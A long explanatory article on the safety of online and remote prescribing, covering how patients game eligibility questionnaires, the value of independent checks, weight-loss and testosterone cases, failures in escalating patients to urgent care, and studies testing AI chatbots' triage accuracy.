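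Another difficulty, which no statistical correction can remove, is that an online client's record contained only what he had chosen to tell the service. If he left out a nitrate, a heart drug that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure when combined with sildenafil, his prescription would have looked safe to the researchers. Their abstract contains a hint that some clients did leave things out. It reports that 60% of online clients had high blood pressure, but that clients listed an average of 0.4 medicines each, so at most 40% can have listed any. If both figures are right, at least one client in five had high blood pressure and listed no medicine for it. Some of these men may simply have been untreated.

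Ordinary doctors also prescribe both drugs to the same men. The Hospitalist describes a Danish study of men with heart disease, 42,073 of whom took nitrates continuously. Between 2000 and 2018, prescriptions of erectile-dysfunction drugs to these men rose from 0.9 to 19.7 per 100 men a year. The researchers found no significant increase in heart attacks, strokes or the other events they tracked, perhaps because the men knew not to take both drugs on the same day. Counting prescriptions that break a rule can therefore overstate the harm, whether or not the prescriptions followed a visit.

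### Patients who learn the answers

Either the patients in these studies had no reason to lie, or the researchers had no way to detect it if they did. Outside the studies, patients sometimes want a drug that an honest answer would deny them. Lying on a questionnaire is easier than lying to a doctor because the questionnaire asks everyone the same questions. If it also shows which answer caused a refusal, an applicant can change that answer and try again. With ten questions, this takes at most ten attempts, and applicants can share the accepted answers with friends.

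Some forms show applicants which answers will be accepted. GPhC's *Weight management medicines and services* (2026), a review of complaints and inspections, cites a complaint about a questionnaire that listed the medicines that would disqualify an applicant. It also cites evidence suggesting that pharmacies used online forums to show customers how to get round eligibility checks, or to promote pharmacies that didn't verify anything. *Online Pharmacies Selling Prescription Drugs*, a 2022 systematic review, describes forms with the acceptable answers already selected, so that a customer could order without reading the questions.

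A service that is easy to deceive also attracts people who have a reason to deceive it. More than half of the users interviewed for *Use of Direct‐to‐Consumer Telemedicine*, an Australian study from 2026, worried about inappropriate prescribing, including to people whose own GP had already refused them. The share of unsuitable applicants may therefore be much higher online than in the practice that refused them, and a form that is good enough for an average patient may not be for these applicants.

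Designers can make deception harder without outside data. They can ask for height and weight instead of asking whether BMI is over 30, withhold the reason for a refusal until a clinician has spoken to the applicant, and keep abandoned answers so that a reviewer can see that an applicant reported a heart condition on the first attempt but not on the second. None of these measures helps when a patient lies on the first attempt. They also have drawbacks, since some people change an answer because they misread the question, and an honest patient deserves to know why a service has refused the drug.

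### Reading the same answer twice

Many services have a clinician review the form. At Hims & Hers, according to *Individual Perceptions of the Efficacy, Quality, and Safety of Sexual Health Care*, patients enter their symptoms, history and medicines, and a licensed clinician then reviews their answers and asks further questions if necessary. How much protection this review adds depends on whether the clinician learns anything that the patient didn't write.

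Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 people request a drug that would be unsafe for them. On the form, 20% give a wrong answer about the problem because they don't know about it or hide it. When the answer is right, a reviewer still overlooks the problem 10% of the time. One reviewer would miss the 200 people with wrong answers and 80 of the other 800, or 280 in all.

A second reviewer who reads the same form will catch 72 of those 80, but none of the 200. If the second reviewer consults the GP's record instead, and that record is wrong or incomplete for an unrelated 20% of patients, the second check also misses 28%, which is 78 of the remaining 280 people.

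| Checks | Unsafe requests missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Form, read once | 280 |
| Form, read by two people | 208 |
| Form and record, with some errors in common | 127 |
| Form and record, with unrelated errors | 78 |

In general, if *s* is the share of wrong answers in each source and *m* the share of visible problems that a reviewer overlooks, then

missed by two readings of one source = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*²

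missed by one reading each of two independent sources = [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]²

Adding more readers of the form never brings the number of missed unsafe requests below 200. A second reader of the form catches 72 unsafe requests, while a reader of the record catches 202 with possibly the same amount of work.

Real sources are rarely independent. The third row of the table shows the result if half of the patients who answer wrongly also have the same error in their record. This is plausible for kidney disease, for example, because if a patient has had no blood test, neither the patient nor the GP will know about the disease. It is less plausible for a patient who hides a diagnosis, because the doctor who made it will usually have recorded it.

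The British rule of February 2025 follows this logic for some drugs. The GPhC says prescribers must not rely on a questionnaire alone for a long list of medicines, including antibiotics, opioids, drugs for long-term conditions and weight-loss drugs. They must verify the patient's information "independently", which for long-term conditions means contacting the GP or another provider, or checking the clinical record. For antibiotics, though, a two-way conversation with the patient can be enough. This is better than rereading the form because the prescriber can ask unexpected questions and hear the patient hesitate, but the information still comes from the same person. The PDA, a pharmacists' union, called the rule a missed opportunity in *GPhC's latest guidance on online prescribing still does not go far enough* (2025).

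### What reviewers find in renewal requests

Renewal requests can still need checking, even though someone has already decided that the patient should have the drug. *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* (Prudencio and Kim, 2021) describes how pharmacy students in Hawaii compared faxed renewal requests with the patient's full record. Over nearly two years, the students made 184 recommendations to the prescribers. The largest group, 75, only concerned quantities, such as supplying 90 tablets instead of 30, but the students also recommended a laboratory test in 43 cases, a follow-up appointment in 23, stopping the drug in 8 and a different dose in 7.

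Prescribers accepted 70% of the recommendations overall, but only three of the seven dose changes and four of the eight proposals to stop a drug. Prudencio and Kim suspect that prescribers were reluctant to change treatment without seeing the patient. If so, a remote check may find a problem that still takes a visit to resolve. The paper doesn't give the total number of requests, so we can't calculate from it how often a renewal needs attention. The study also had no comparison group, and the prescribers might have spotted some of these problems themselves.

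After the prescriber signs, the pharmacist checks the prescription again. In the US, this check can be limited for renewals. *Medication-Related Problems Identified Through Continuous Medication Monitoring* notes that requirements vary across the country and that pharmacists might not review refills at all. Even a careful pharmacist can check a prescription only against the information the pharmacy has, which seldom includes test results.

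In October 2014, Chiba University Hospital in Japan began printing test results next to the drugs they were relevant to and giving patients the sheet to take to their pharmacy with the prescription. In *Usability assessment of drug-linking laboratory data listed on prescriptions for outpatients*, Yokoyama, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) counted the pharmacists' queries before and after the change.

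| | Year before | Four years after, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 239,471 | 1,006,422 |
| Queries based on test results | 4 | 2,629 |
| Prescriptions changed as a result | 2 | 651 |
| Changes per 1,000 prescriptions | 0.008 | 0.65 |

The pharmacists had already made 8,501 queries that year. The largest group, 31%, concerned prescribing errors and patients' requests. Almost none concerned test results, because the pharmacists couldn't see them. Once they could, they prevented 153 prescriptions of a contraindicated drug in four years. More than 80% of the changes concerned kidney function. In one case, a pharmacist saw that a patient's kidneys were too weak for the blood thinner dabigatran, and the doctor switched the patient to another.

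This is close to a real-world trial of the calculation above. The same number of people checked, but the second check now had its own source of information. But it was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and nobody followed the patients to see how many would have come to harm. Three in four queries, about 2,000 phone calls, led to no change. Hospital outpatients are sicker than most people who renew a prescription, so a service for healthy 30-year-olds should expect far fewer than 0.65 changes per 1,000.

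The sheet also marked any test with no result in the past 100 days. An automated service with access to the laboratory's dates could do the same and withhold renewal until the patient has had the test.

### Weight-loss injections

All the weaknesses of the remote check appear in the prescribing of drugs known as GLP-1s, chiefly semaglutide (Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro). Patients inject them once a week, starting at a low dose and increasing it in steps, and want them badly enough to pay for them. According to *Everything you need to know about GLP-1s for weight loss* (Krol, 2026), around 2.5 million people a month were getting them privately in the UK at the end of 2025.

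Eligibility depends mainly on body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The usual threshold is 30. A woman who is 1.65 m tall and weighs 75 kg has a BMI of 27.5. To qualify, she only has to type 82 instead of 75. She could also claim to have a condition such as high blood pressure, because some people with weight-related illnesses qualify at a lower BMI.

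Relying on the woman's word for her starting weight also makes a later check unreliable, even if the later measurement is accurate. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Staying safe with online pharmacies* cites NICE's advice to consider stopping the drug if the patient has not lost at least 5% of their weight after 12 weeks on the full dose. If the woman then reports her true weight of 75 kg, she appears to have lost 8.5% without losing anything.

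For weight-loss drugs, the GPhC requires the prescriber to verify weight, height or BMI by video, in person, from the clinical record or through another healthcare provider, and a phone call is not enough. Video should reveal when a thin person claims to be obese, which matters most for people with eating disorders. But nobody can see a 7 kg difference on a screen unless the patient steps onto scales in front of the camera. In its *Providing weight management services FAQs*, the regulator also expects services to repeat the check periodically and to send patients elsewhere if the figures can't be verified.

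The rule has not ended the problem. The GPhC received 208 complaints and other reports of concern about weight-loss medicines in 2024 and 1,099 in 2025. Of the two-year total, 11% were about how services verified BMI. Some reports described services that relied on questionnaires alone or accepted photographs that anyone could alter. Others described supplies to people who were pregnant, under 18 or had a history of eating disorders. Some services had raised the dose automatically, even after patients wrote in with reasons not to, such as side effects.

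These figures can't show whether prescribing got worse. The regulator counted reports as they came in and did not review what investigators later found. Publicity about the new rule probably prompted more people to complain, and many complaints were about late deliveries, refunds and a price rise. The inspection results are less alarming. In 77 inspection reports that mentioned these medicines, inspectors marked about 5% of the individual standards as unmet or needing improvement, though these results cover pharmacies' procedures and not patients.

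Checks can also be too strict or too intrusive. Some pharmacies rejected weights that wheelchair users had taken on a hoist scale, and others demanded photographs of customers in their underwear and told them that the regulator required it. A GP's record is a good second source only if somebody has time to consult it. GPs complained that online prescribers were asking them to confirm that the drug was suitable, which moved the work and the responsibility to a practice that had not offered the service.

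In October 2026 a committee of MPs recommended giving properly regulated pharmacies and online providers secure access to patient records, because they currently have to rely on patients' word (Marshall, 2026, *Give private providers secure access to patient records for weight-loss jabs*). Access would help most with checking diagnoses and other medicines, and less with checking weight, since a GP may not have weighed the patient for years.

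In the US, the dose has caused as much trouble as eligibility. Many Americans use compounded semaglutide, which a pharmacy prepares itself and often sells in a vial with a separate syringe, whereas Wegovy comes in a pen that delivers a preset dose. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, has warned of patients who injected five to 20 times the intended amount, some of whom needed hospital treatment. Several had instructions to draw up 5 units and drew up 50. The syringes were made for insulin, and 100 units on the scale equal one millilitre, so

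dose in milligrams = units ÷ 100 × concentration in milligrams per millilitre

At 5 mg per millilitre, 5 units contain the usual starting dose of 0.25 mg. But compounding pharmacies sell different concentrations, so 5 units from another vial may contain twice as much or half as much.

A follow-up questionnaire would probably miss this error, because a patient who believes that the 50 mark means 5 will report a dose of 5 units. A nurse who watched the first injection would see the mistake at once, and a photo of the filled syringe might show it nearly as well. One patient couldn't get clear instructions from the telemedicine provider, searched online instead and took five times the dose.

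Professionals made the same mistakes. One prescribed 25 units instead of 5, and another prescribed 20 instead of 2, which gave three patients ten times the intended dose. Software that stored the drug's concentration would have done this conversion correctly every time. A preset pen is safer still because the patient has nothing to convert. The same is true of a tablet, and Marshall (2026), in *PJ view*, reports that Wegovy has been available in the UK in tablet form since July 2026. But switching to a tablet doesn't help confirm that the person taking it is eligible.

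By 31 May 2026 the FDA had received 990 reports of adverse events with compounded semaglutide and more than 730 with compounded tirzepatide. The reports cover all kinds of side effects, many of which also occur with the approved drugs, and the agency often can't tell whether the drug caused them. It also thinks many cases go unreported, because most compounding pharmacies have no legal duty to report them. Without knowing how many people used the compounded drugs, we can't tell from these totals how risky the drugs are or how much of the risk comes from the missing visit. The agency announced in February 2026 that it intended to act against unapproved GLP-1 drugs, according to references in AJMC (2026).

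### When a refusal costs the company money

A service can ignore an accurate measurement. In a study published in 2022, the urologist Justin Dubin posed as a customer of seven US companies that sell testosterone online. He gave real blood samples and said that he was 34, had low energy and a low sex drive, and wanted children in the future. Testosterone treatment can suppress sperm production, so his wish for children was itself a reason for caution. He told Denver7, in *What are the risks of testosterone replacement therapy*, that his testosterone level was 675 and that US urology guidelines recommend treatment only below 300. Six of the seven companies offered him the drug.

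According to HealthDay's *It's "buyer beware" when it comes to getting testosterone supplements online*, six companies had no threshold for treatment, and only one asked about heart disease or plans for children. One customer with one story can't give a reliable error rate, and Dubin did not visit seven ordinary clinics for comparison. But this failure differed in kind from those in the contraception study. The contraception companies also earned money from each prescription, yet they turned away nearly everyone they should have. They had built the official list of contraindications into their forms, whereas most of the testosterone companies had no cutoff for refusing treatment.

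Managers at Done, a Californian company that charged a monthly subscription for access to Adderall and other stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), deliberately weakened the check. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of illegally distributing the drugs and conspiring to commit healthcare fraud. Stempel reported for Reuters that this was the first federal prosecution of a telehealth company's alleged drug distribution. DEA's *Digital Health Company Cofounder/CEO and Clinical President Convicted in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2025) summarises trial evidence that Done limited first appointments to less than half the usual length of a psychiatric examination. The company refused to pay clinicians for follow-up care but paid nurse practitioners up to $60,000 a month to renew prescriptions without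 any contact with the patient.

Patients could keep getting stimulants for years through an automatically generated monthly email, and some prescriptions continued after the patient had died. Checking who was making the request would have stopped those. Parents of other patients repeatedly warned Done about problems the form could not detect, saying that their children had bipolar disorder or had become psychotic on Adderall, but the company kept supplying the drug.

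## Passing the patient on when something is wrong

Noticing a problem is only the first of four steps in escalation, as the parents who warned Done found out. Someone has to recognise the warning sign, decide how urgent it is, hand the patient over with the information the next person needs, and confirm that this person has seen the patient. All four steps have to work. If each works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, only about two patients in three get through all of them (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

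Much of what we know about how these steps fail at a distance comes from general practice in the UK. In *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters*, Payne, Clarke and colleagues (2023) collected 95 safety incidents: 69 complaints, 16 closed compensation claims and 10 cases from telephone advice services. Nearly all involved phone calls. The researchers also followed 12 practices for two years to see how staff prevented such incidents. They changed ages, genders and clinical details before publication, so the cases below show what went wrong but don't describe real individuals.

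### How each step fails

A woman 28 weeks pregnant rang NHS 111, the health service's advice line, because she thought she was leaking urine. The call handler accepted this and opened the script for urinary problems. Neither the handler nor the clinician who took over recognised that her waters had broken early, and she lost the chance to get early steroids for her premature baby. A doctor in a clinic can make the same mistake, but a script makes it harder to correct because the first answer determines all the later questions. In another case, parents sent photographs because their baby turned a funny colour when feeding. The baby had dark skin, and the clinician who looked at the pictures missed the bluish tinge caused by a serious heart defect.

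A man with chronic lung disease called because he was getting more breathless. Staff asked him whether it was an emergency, which left him to judge the urgency himself, the hardest judgement in the process. He said no, so they booked him in for two weeks later, and he died before the appointment.

Handover can fail even when the first two steps have gone well. A receptionist told a woman in her 70s with sudden breathlessness that she would put her on the doctor's emergency call-back list, but a patient in the waiting room distracted the receptionist and she forgot. The woman died that afternoon. Information can also get worse as it passes from one person to the next. A GP who receives a diagnosis instead of a list of symptoms has less reason to consider other causes. In one case, an out-of-hours service told an elderly woman by phone that she had constipation, and her GP then prescribed laxatives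 without seeing her. She had a trapped hernia that was blocking her bowel, and she died in the operating theatre.

Services often skip the last step, confirming that the patient was seen, because by then the patient appears to be someone else's responsibility. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber to hospital records. NHS 111 advised callers to go to an emergency department in 241,174 calls, but only 68.6% of these patients arrived within 48 hours. Some of the others may have gone to a minor injuries unit, which the study did not count, and some probably got better, but the call handlers had no way of knowing which patients these were.

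### What a clinic does without a rule

Some of these steps happen in a clinic because everyone is in the same building. A trainee GP interviewed by Payne and colleagues took a call from a 53-year-old smoker with diabetes who had been vomiting and wanted painkillers for his sinuses. The story did not quite make sense, so the trainee persuaded him to come in, and found him lying down in the waiting room. In person he admitted to shoulder pain, and the hospital diagnosed a heart attack. The trainee could act on a vague suspicion without having to justify it because an examination room was available.

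Handing over a patient is easier when the colleague is nearby. In *Barriers to Telemedicine Use* (Patel, Berlin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of clinicians at a Michigan hospital system, one respondent complained that they could no longer "walk down the hall" and ask the social worker to see a patient. Someone who hands over a patient in person also finds out at once whether the colleague has understood and is free.

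A waiting room also gives staff a chance to correct their first decision on urgency. If a nurse isn't sure how ill someone is, the patient can sit there for half an hour while the nurse checks on them from time to time. Once a phone call ends or a patient closes an online form, staff can no longer see them, and the decision stands until the patient gets in touch again. Because checking on waiting patients needs no written rule, it is as easy to leave out of an automated replacement as the receptionists' checks on repeat prescriptions.

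Clinics are much less reliable at checking that patients reach the next service. *Completion of Recommended Tests and Referrals in Telehealth vs In-Person Visits* (Zhong, Amat and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,133 orders from two primary care sites in Boston. Patients completed 58% of the tests and referrals that clinicians ordered in person and 43% of those ordered by phone or video. Nobody reminded either group. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in-person patients may have done better because checkout staff sometimes helped them book. But patients also completed 57% of the orders that clinicians placed without any visit, so help at checkout can't fully explain the difference between in-person and telehealth orders. Nearly all of that difference came from colonoscopies. For suspicious skin lesions, only about 62% of patients saw a dermatologist within 90 days, however the clinician had referred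 them.

### Safety-netting

Safety-netting matters more when a service can't keep observing patients, because they have to monitor themselves. Hammersley and colleagues found it about as common remotely as in person, but Payne and colleagues, who looked at what clinicians had said, judged the safety-netting advice inadequate in many of the incidents they studied.

In one of these, a 40-year-old woman called six weeks after a caesarean section with shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and a dry cough. She was told to take a COVID test, and to ring 111 if she developed a productive cough, fever or pain. The next day she collapsed and died from a blood clot in the lung. The advice was specific, but the warning signs it listed were those of a chest infection. Safety-netting protects a patient against a wrong diagnosis only if it includes the signs of the dangerous alternatives. An automated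 service that bases its advice on its diagnosis will repeat this error every time the diagnosis is wrong.

Staff can also take back part of the work. One Monday a duty doctor had no appointments left for a patient with a week-long stomach pain. The doctor asked a member of staff to phone the patient, ask "are you OK to wait until tomorrow?" and explain when to call back. Out-of-hours services have their own rules of thumb, such as never assessing abdominal pain by phone, and seeing a child in person if the parent rings a second time. Under the second rule, the repeat call is itself a warning sign. An online questionnaire can't apply that rule if it handles every submission as a new case.

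We can't tell from these incidents how often remote care harms patients. Payne and colleagues found fewer than 100 despite searching several years of records, and call such harm extremely rare. But patients who come to harm don't always complain, and nobody counted the consultations that went well. The researchers also say they can't be certain that using the phone caused the harm in any particular case.

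### How cautious a service should be

Every service that sends some patients to urgent care has to decide how much suspicion justifies a referral. If it refers more people, it misses fewer emergencies but makes more needless referrals. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) show how steep this trade-off can be. They gave each chatbot 112 written psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) too low, always by one level, to "urgent", which means care within 24 to 48 hours. All their other errors overstated the urgency.

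Suppose a service receives 1,000 such cases, in a made-up mix. It can send only the people the chatbot rates as emergencies to emergency care, or it can also send those rated as urgent.

| True urgency | Cases | Outcome counted | Send "emergency" only | Send "urgent" too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 50 | Missed | 3 | 0 |
| Within 24–48 hours | 150 | Sent needlessly | 71 | 150 |
| Within a week | 300 | Sent needlessly | 17 | 241 |
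| Routine | 500 | Sent needlessly | 0 | 16 |
| All non-emergencies | 950 | Sent needlessly | 88 | 407 |

(The 17, 0 and 16 are estimates from the average size of the chatbots' errors at each level.) The more cautious setting finds three more emergencies and sends 319 more people who don't need to go, or more than 100 for each emergency. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many needless referrals the service would accept to avoid missing one emergency. If that number is *k*, it should send a patient whenever

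probability of an emergency > 1 / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 100, that means sending anyone with a chance of about 1% or more. The zero in the table is less certain than it looks, because the 415 results come from testing 15 chatbots on only 28 written emergencies.

Needless referrals also do harm. They fill emergency departments, and people who have gone for nothing may ignore the next warning. At one practice that Payne and colleagues visited, staff had argued about whether receptionists were putting too many patients on the urgent list. The doctors decided that they, not the receptionists, should carry the risk in doubtful cases, and told staff to mark those cases as urgent. This only works if the doctors have time to look at everyone on the list.

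Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while more skill can reduce both. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) compared 972,221 calls about children. Advisers with clinical training recommended care at home in 31% of calls, compared with 0.9% for advisers without it. The trained advisers sent fewer children to emergency departments, and those they sent were more likely to need admission. Children they advised to stay at home or see a GP were less likely to be admitted by another route over the following week. Calls weren't randomly assigned, and families who reached a clinician had usually already spoken to an ordinary call handler, so part of the benefit may come from a second conversation.

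### Distance or a stranger

*Virtual Visits With Own Family Physician vs Outside Family Physician* (Lapointe-Shaw, Salahub and colleagues, 2023) studied people in Ontario who had a regular family doctor and a phone or video visit between April 2021 and March 2022. It matched 942,983 patients who had consulted a doctor outside their practice with the same number who had consulted their own, based on age, health, diagnosis, earlier visits and other factors. Within a week, 3.3% of patients who had consulted an outside doctor went to an emergency department, compared with 2.0% of those who had consulted their own, or one extra emergency visit for every 77 consultations with an outside doctor. Among patients of known direct-to-consumer clinics, the figure was 6.2%, compared with 2.1% for matched patients who had consulted their own doctor.

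Both groups consulted remotely, so distance can't explain the gap. To study distance itself, Kiran, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual Care and Emergency Department Use During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared nearly 13 million Ontarians by how much of their own doctor's work was remote. Patients whose doctors did more than 80%, but not all, of their work remotely made 242 emergency visits per 1,000 people over nine months in 2021, compared with 470 for patients whose doctors saw everyone in person. The same doctors' patients had differed almost as much in 2019, before the pandemic, so the difference doesn't mean that remote care keeps people out of hospital. Comparing changes over time is fairer, and slightly less favourable to remote care. Emergency visits fell by 11% among patients of the mostly remote doctors and by 14% among patients of doctors who worked about half remotely. Any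 effect of distance itself appears to be small when patients have a regular doctor who can also see them in person.

Unlike a family doctor, a direct-to-consumer doctor does not know the patient and has no examination room. An earlier Ontario study, *Characteristics and Health Care Use of Patients Attending Virtual Walk-in Clinics*, found that only 0.2% of patients at virtual walk-in clinics saw the same doctor in person within 30 days, compared with 11% of people who had a virtual visit with any family doctor. If a doctor at a virtual clinic is worried, the emergency department may be the only place to send the patient. This would explain why the risk was about 1.7 times as high after a visit to outside doctors in general, some of whom worked at walk-in clinics with examination rooms, but three times as high after a visit to a purely virtual clinic.

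Other explanations are possible. People who believe their problem is urgent may choose whichever doctor is available soonest, then go to hospital anyway. Lapointe-Shaw and colleagues checked for hidden differences between the groups by counting emergency visits for serious car crashes, which the choice of doctor should not affect. Patients of outside doctors had 129 such visits and the others had 97, so the groups were not fully alike, but the researchers calculated that a difference of this size was too small to explain the main result.

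An emergency visit also isn't necessarily a failure, since it may mean that the doctor recognised a danger and the patient followed the advice. The excess was greatest on the first day, as one would expect if doctors were sending patients on. It was larger for minor problems than for serious ones, so much of it may be people waiting hours in an emergency department for an examination their own practice could have done in ten minutes.

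### Testing AI triage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested this advice on 30 medical scenarios, each written with and without test results and vital signs. The researchers made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles to getting care, or having friends or family play down the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had set the correct levels in advance.

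In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of seeking emergency care. It rated 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were, although it never sent these patients to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its recommendation shifted in 13% of responses when friends or family had played down the symptoms and in 3% when nobody had. Slightly more than half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. A GP interviewed by Payne and colleagues met the same problem when a father seemed unconcerned about his sick child. The GP switched to video and saw that the child was struggling to breathe.

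The 52% figure became the study's best-known result, but it comes from just two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. Including these responses would lower the rate to 17%, so the percentage mostly reflects which emergencies the researchers chose.

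A second objection is that no patient talks to a chatbot like this. The prompt demanded a single letter and ruled out questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one variant of each of the 60 cases to six newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied both the wording of the case and the form of the answer. For the same emergencies, the share of answers that scored too low was:

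| | Answer is a single letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | 21% | 50% |

In the rewritten cases, every free-text answer that scored too low had advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, and usually the same day. For the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms, for example, the advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The scale had no category for that advice, so the AI models used as judges scored it as "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample considered most of the answers safe and didn't agree that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency.

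Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that its answers were better than reported. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergency cases in the single variant that both teams used. But Fraile Navarro's results show that neither 52% nor 17% is a reliable estimate of how often a chatbot misses emergencies in ordinary use.

About 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. This is sensible advice for someone who has a glucose meter and feels well enough to use it, but like any safety-netting, it leaves the patient to decide how urgent the problem is, get to hospital and explain everything again on arrival. In a conversation, the chatbot could ask for the reading and revise its advice, though neither study tested this. It could not check in person on a patient who stopped replying.

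Models also differ in how often they rate high-risk cases too low. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested them with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Developers replace their models every few months, so a service needs to run such a test on the version it will use, and again after each update.

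### Signs of suicide risk

ChatGPT Health can show a banner reading "Help is available", with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the US. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with the case of a 27-year-old who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variants of the case. When they added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, it appeared in none. They then added five more scenarios, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions of the suicide cases. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

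In the case with the pills, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the doctors had counted as acceptable, whether or not the banner appeared. But without the banner, the patient did not get the link that would have let him speak to someone that night.

OpenAI had already acknowledged, in a post titled *Helping people when they need it most*, that its models' behaviour in mental health conversations needed particular attention. It is unclear whether newer chatbots are better at recognising a crisis. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families, nearly all released between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of psychiatric emergencies recognised rose by 7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Grok, stayed the same for GPT-5 and fell by 4 for Gemini Pro. Each change is only one or two of the 28 emergency cases,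 so it could easily be chance. Most of the models already recognised the great majority of these cases.

The test was easier than real life in that each chatbot received a single message, typically of more than 500 words, containing every fact it needed. Someone in crisis may write one line, or may not mention suicide at all. When the chatbots missed an emergency, they had often identified that the person was getting much worse but treated the absence of active suicidal intent or violence as reassuring. They reported high confidence in all 23 answers that missed an emergency, so having a human check only the answers the chatbot was unsure about would have caught none of them.

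Even if a banner always appeared, the person would still have to make the call and tell the story again, and the company might never learn whether they did. In one of the practices that Payne and colleagues visited, a receptionist was working through routine requests by text message. One patient, who wanted to renew a sick note, had mentioned in the free-text box that they felt suicidal. The receptionist moved the request to the duty doctor's list for urgent calls, so the patient, who had not asked for help, did not have to do anything more to get it.

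### Building the route

That list worked because someone was responsible for it. Every escalation needs a named recipient, such as today's duty doctor, and a deputy for when that doctor is busy or ill. Sending it to "the clinical team" is not enough, because each member can assume that another has dealt with it. The recipient also needs to see what the patient said, not just the service's conclusion, so that they might catch an error like the constipation diagnosis.

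It also needs a time limit that matches the urgency, and a set response if the limit passes. If a man reports chest tightness on an online renewal form, the service might give the duty doctor an hour to open the message. If it is still unopened after that, the software should alert the deputy and phone the patient, rather than send the same doctor another reminder. A limit like this would also have exposed the receptionist's forgotten call-back, provided that she or the software had recorded the call before she was distracted. An AI renewal service, such as the one in Utah's pilot, has to set a limit and a response for every request it declines to handle itself.

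Checking that a patient arrived requires information from the place that was expecting them. In a Kenyan programme for mothers and infants, health workers and their supervisors exchanged text messages after each referral, and patients completed 92% of 3,967 referrals. *Leveraging telemedicine to improve MNCH uptake in Kenya* gives a higher figure, 97%, for the comparison site, so it is not clear that the messages raised attendance. But the programme knew that one referral in twelve had failed, whereas NHS 111 staff could not tell which callers had stayed at home. A service that knows which patients did not arrive can phone them.

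Finally, patients need a way to ask for a person, because they sometimes know something is wrong but can't say so on the form. One complaint that Payne and colleagues read came from the daughter of an elderly man who couldn't use his practice's online triage system. He phoned instead, but the practice had not allowed the staff who answered to help him. They sent him back to the website and told him to get a relative to fill in the form.

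## Deciding which checks can be dropped

The elderly man who couldn't use his practice's website was kept from care by the service that had replaced the visit. A compulsory visit does the same to people who can't take a day off work, live far from a clinic or are afraid of who might see them there. Anyone deciding whether to keep a check should count that harm as part of its cost. The check is worth keeping if

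*p* × *e* × *H* > *d* × *L* + *C*

The left side is the harm the check prevents, averaged over everyone who wants the service. *p* is the share of them who have the dangerous problem, *e* is the share of those problems that only this check would catch in time, and *H* is the harm that each catch prevents. On the right side, *d* is the share of people who go without care or get it late because of the check, and *L* is the harm this does to each of them. *C* is the other burdens per person, such as staff time, travel and false alarms.

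A good substitute lowers *e* because it leaves less for the original check to catch. *L* includes only care that would have helped the person, so if Done should have refused someone a stimulant, that person loses nothing by staying away. Designers most easily overlook *d*, because a clinic has records of the patients it saw but not of the people who never came.

Different kinds of harm are hard to measure on one scale, but knowing how many times worse one is than another is often enough to decide whether to drop a check. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a check prevents serious harm to 2 people in every 10,000 and keeps 100 others from getting care. Even if it has no other drawbacks, the check is worth keeping only if each of the 2 would have suffered more than 50 times as much as each of the 100. A stroke is probably that much worse than two more weeks of eczema, but not than years of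 untreated high blood pressure, which itself causes strokes.

### Abortion pills without a routine scan

Before the pandemic, every woman in Great Britain who wanted a medical abortion, which uses two drugs instead of surgery, had to visit a clinic for an ultrasound scan. The scan dated the pregnancy and could show whether it was in the womb. An ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb, can rupture and cause dangerous bleeding, and the abortion drugs have no effect on it.

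In spring 2020 the British governments allowed women to take both abortion drugs at home, and clinics replaced the routine scan with questions by phone or video about the date of the last period, symptoms, and risk factors for ectopic pregnancy. If the answers suggested a low risk and a pregnancy of less than ten weeks, the woman got the pills by post or collected them. Otherwise she came in for a scan. In the rule's terms, the questions separate women with a low *p*, for whom a scan is not worth doing, from those with a higher *p*, for whom it may be.

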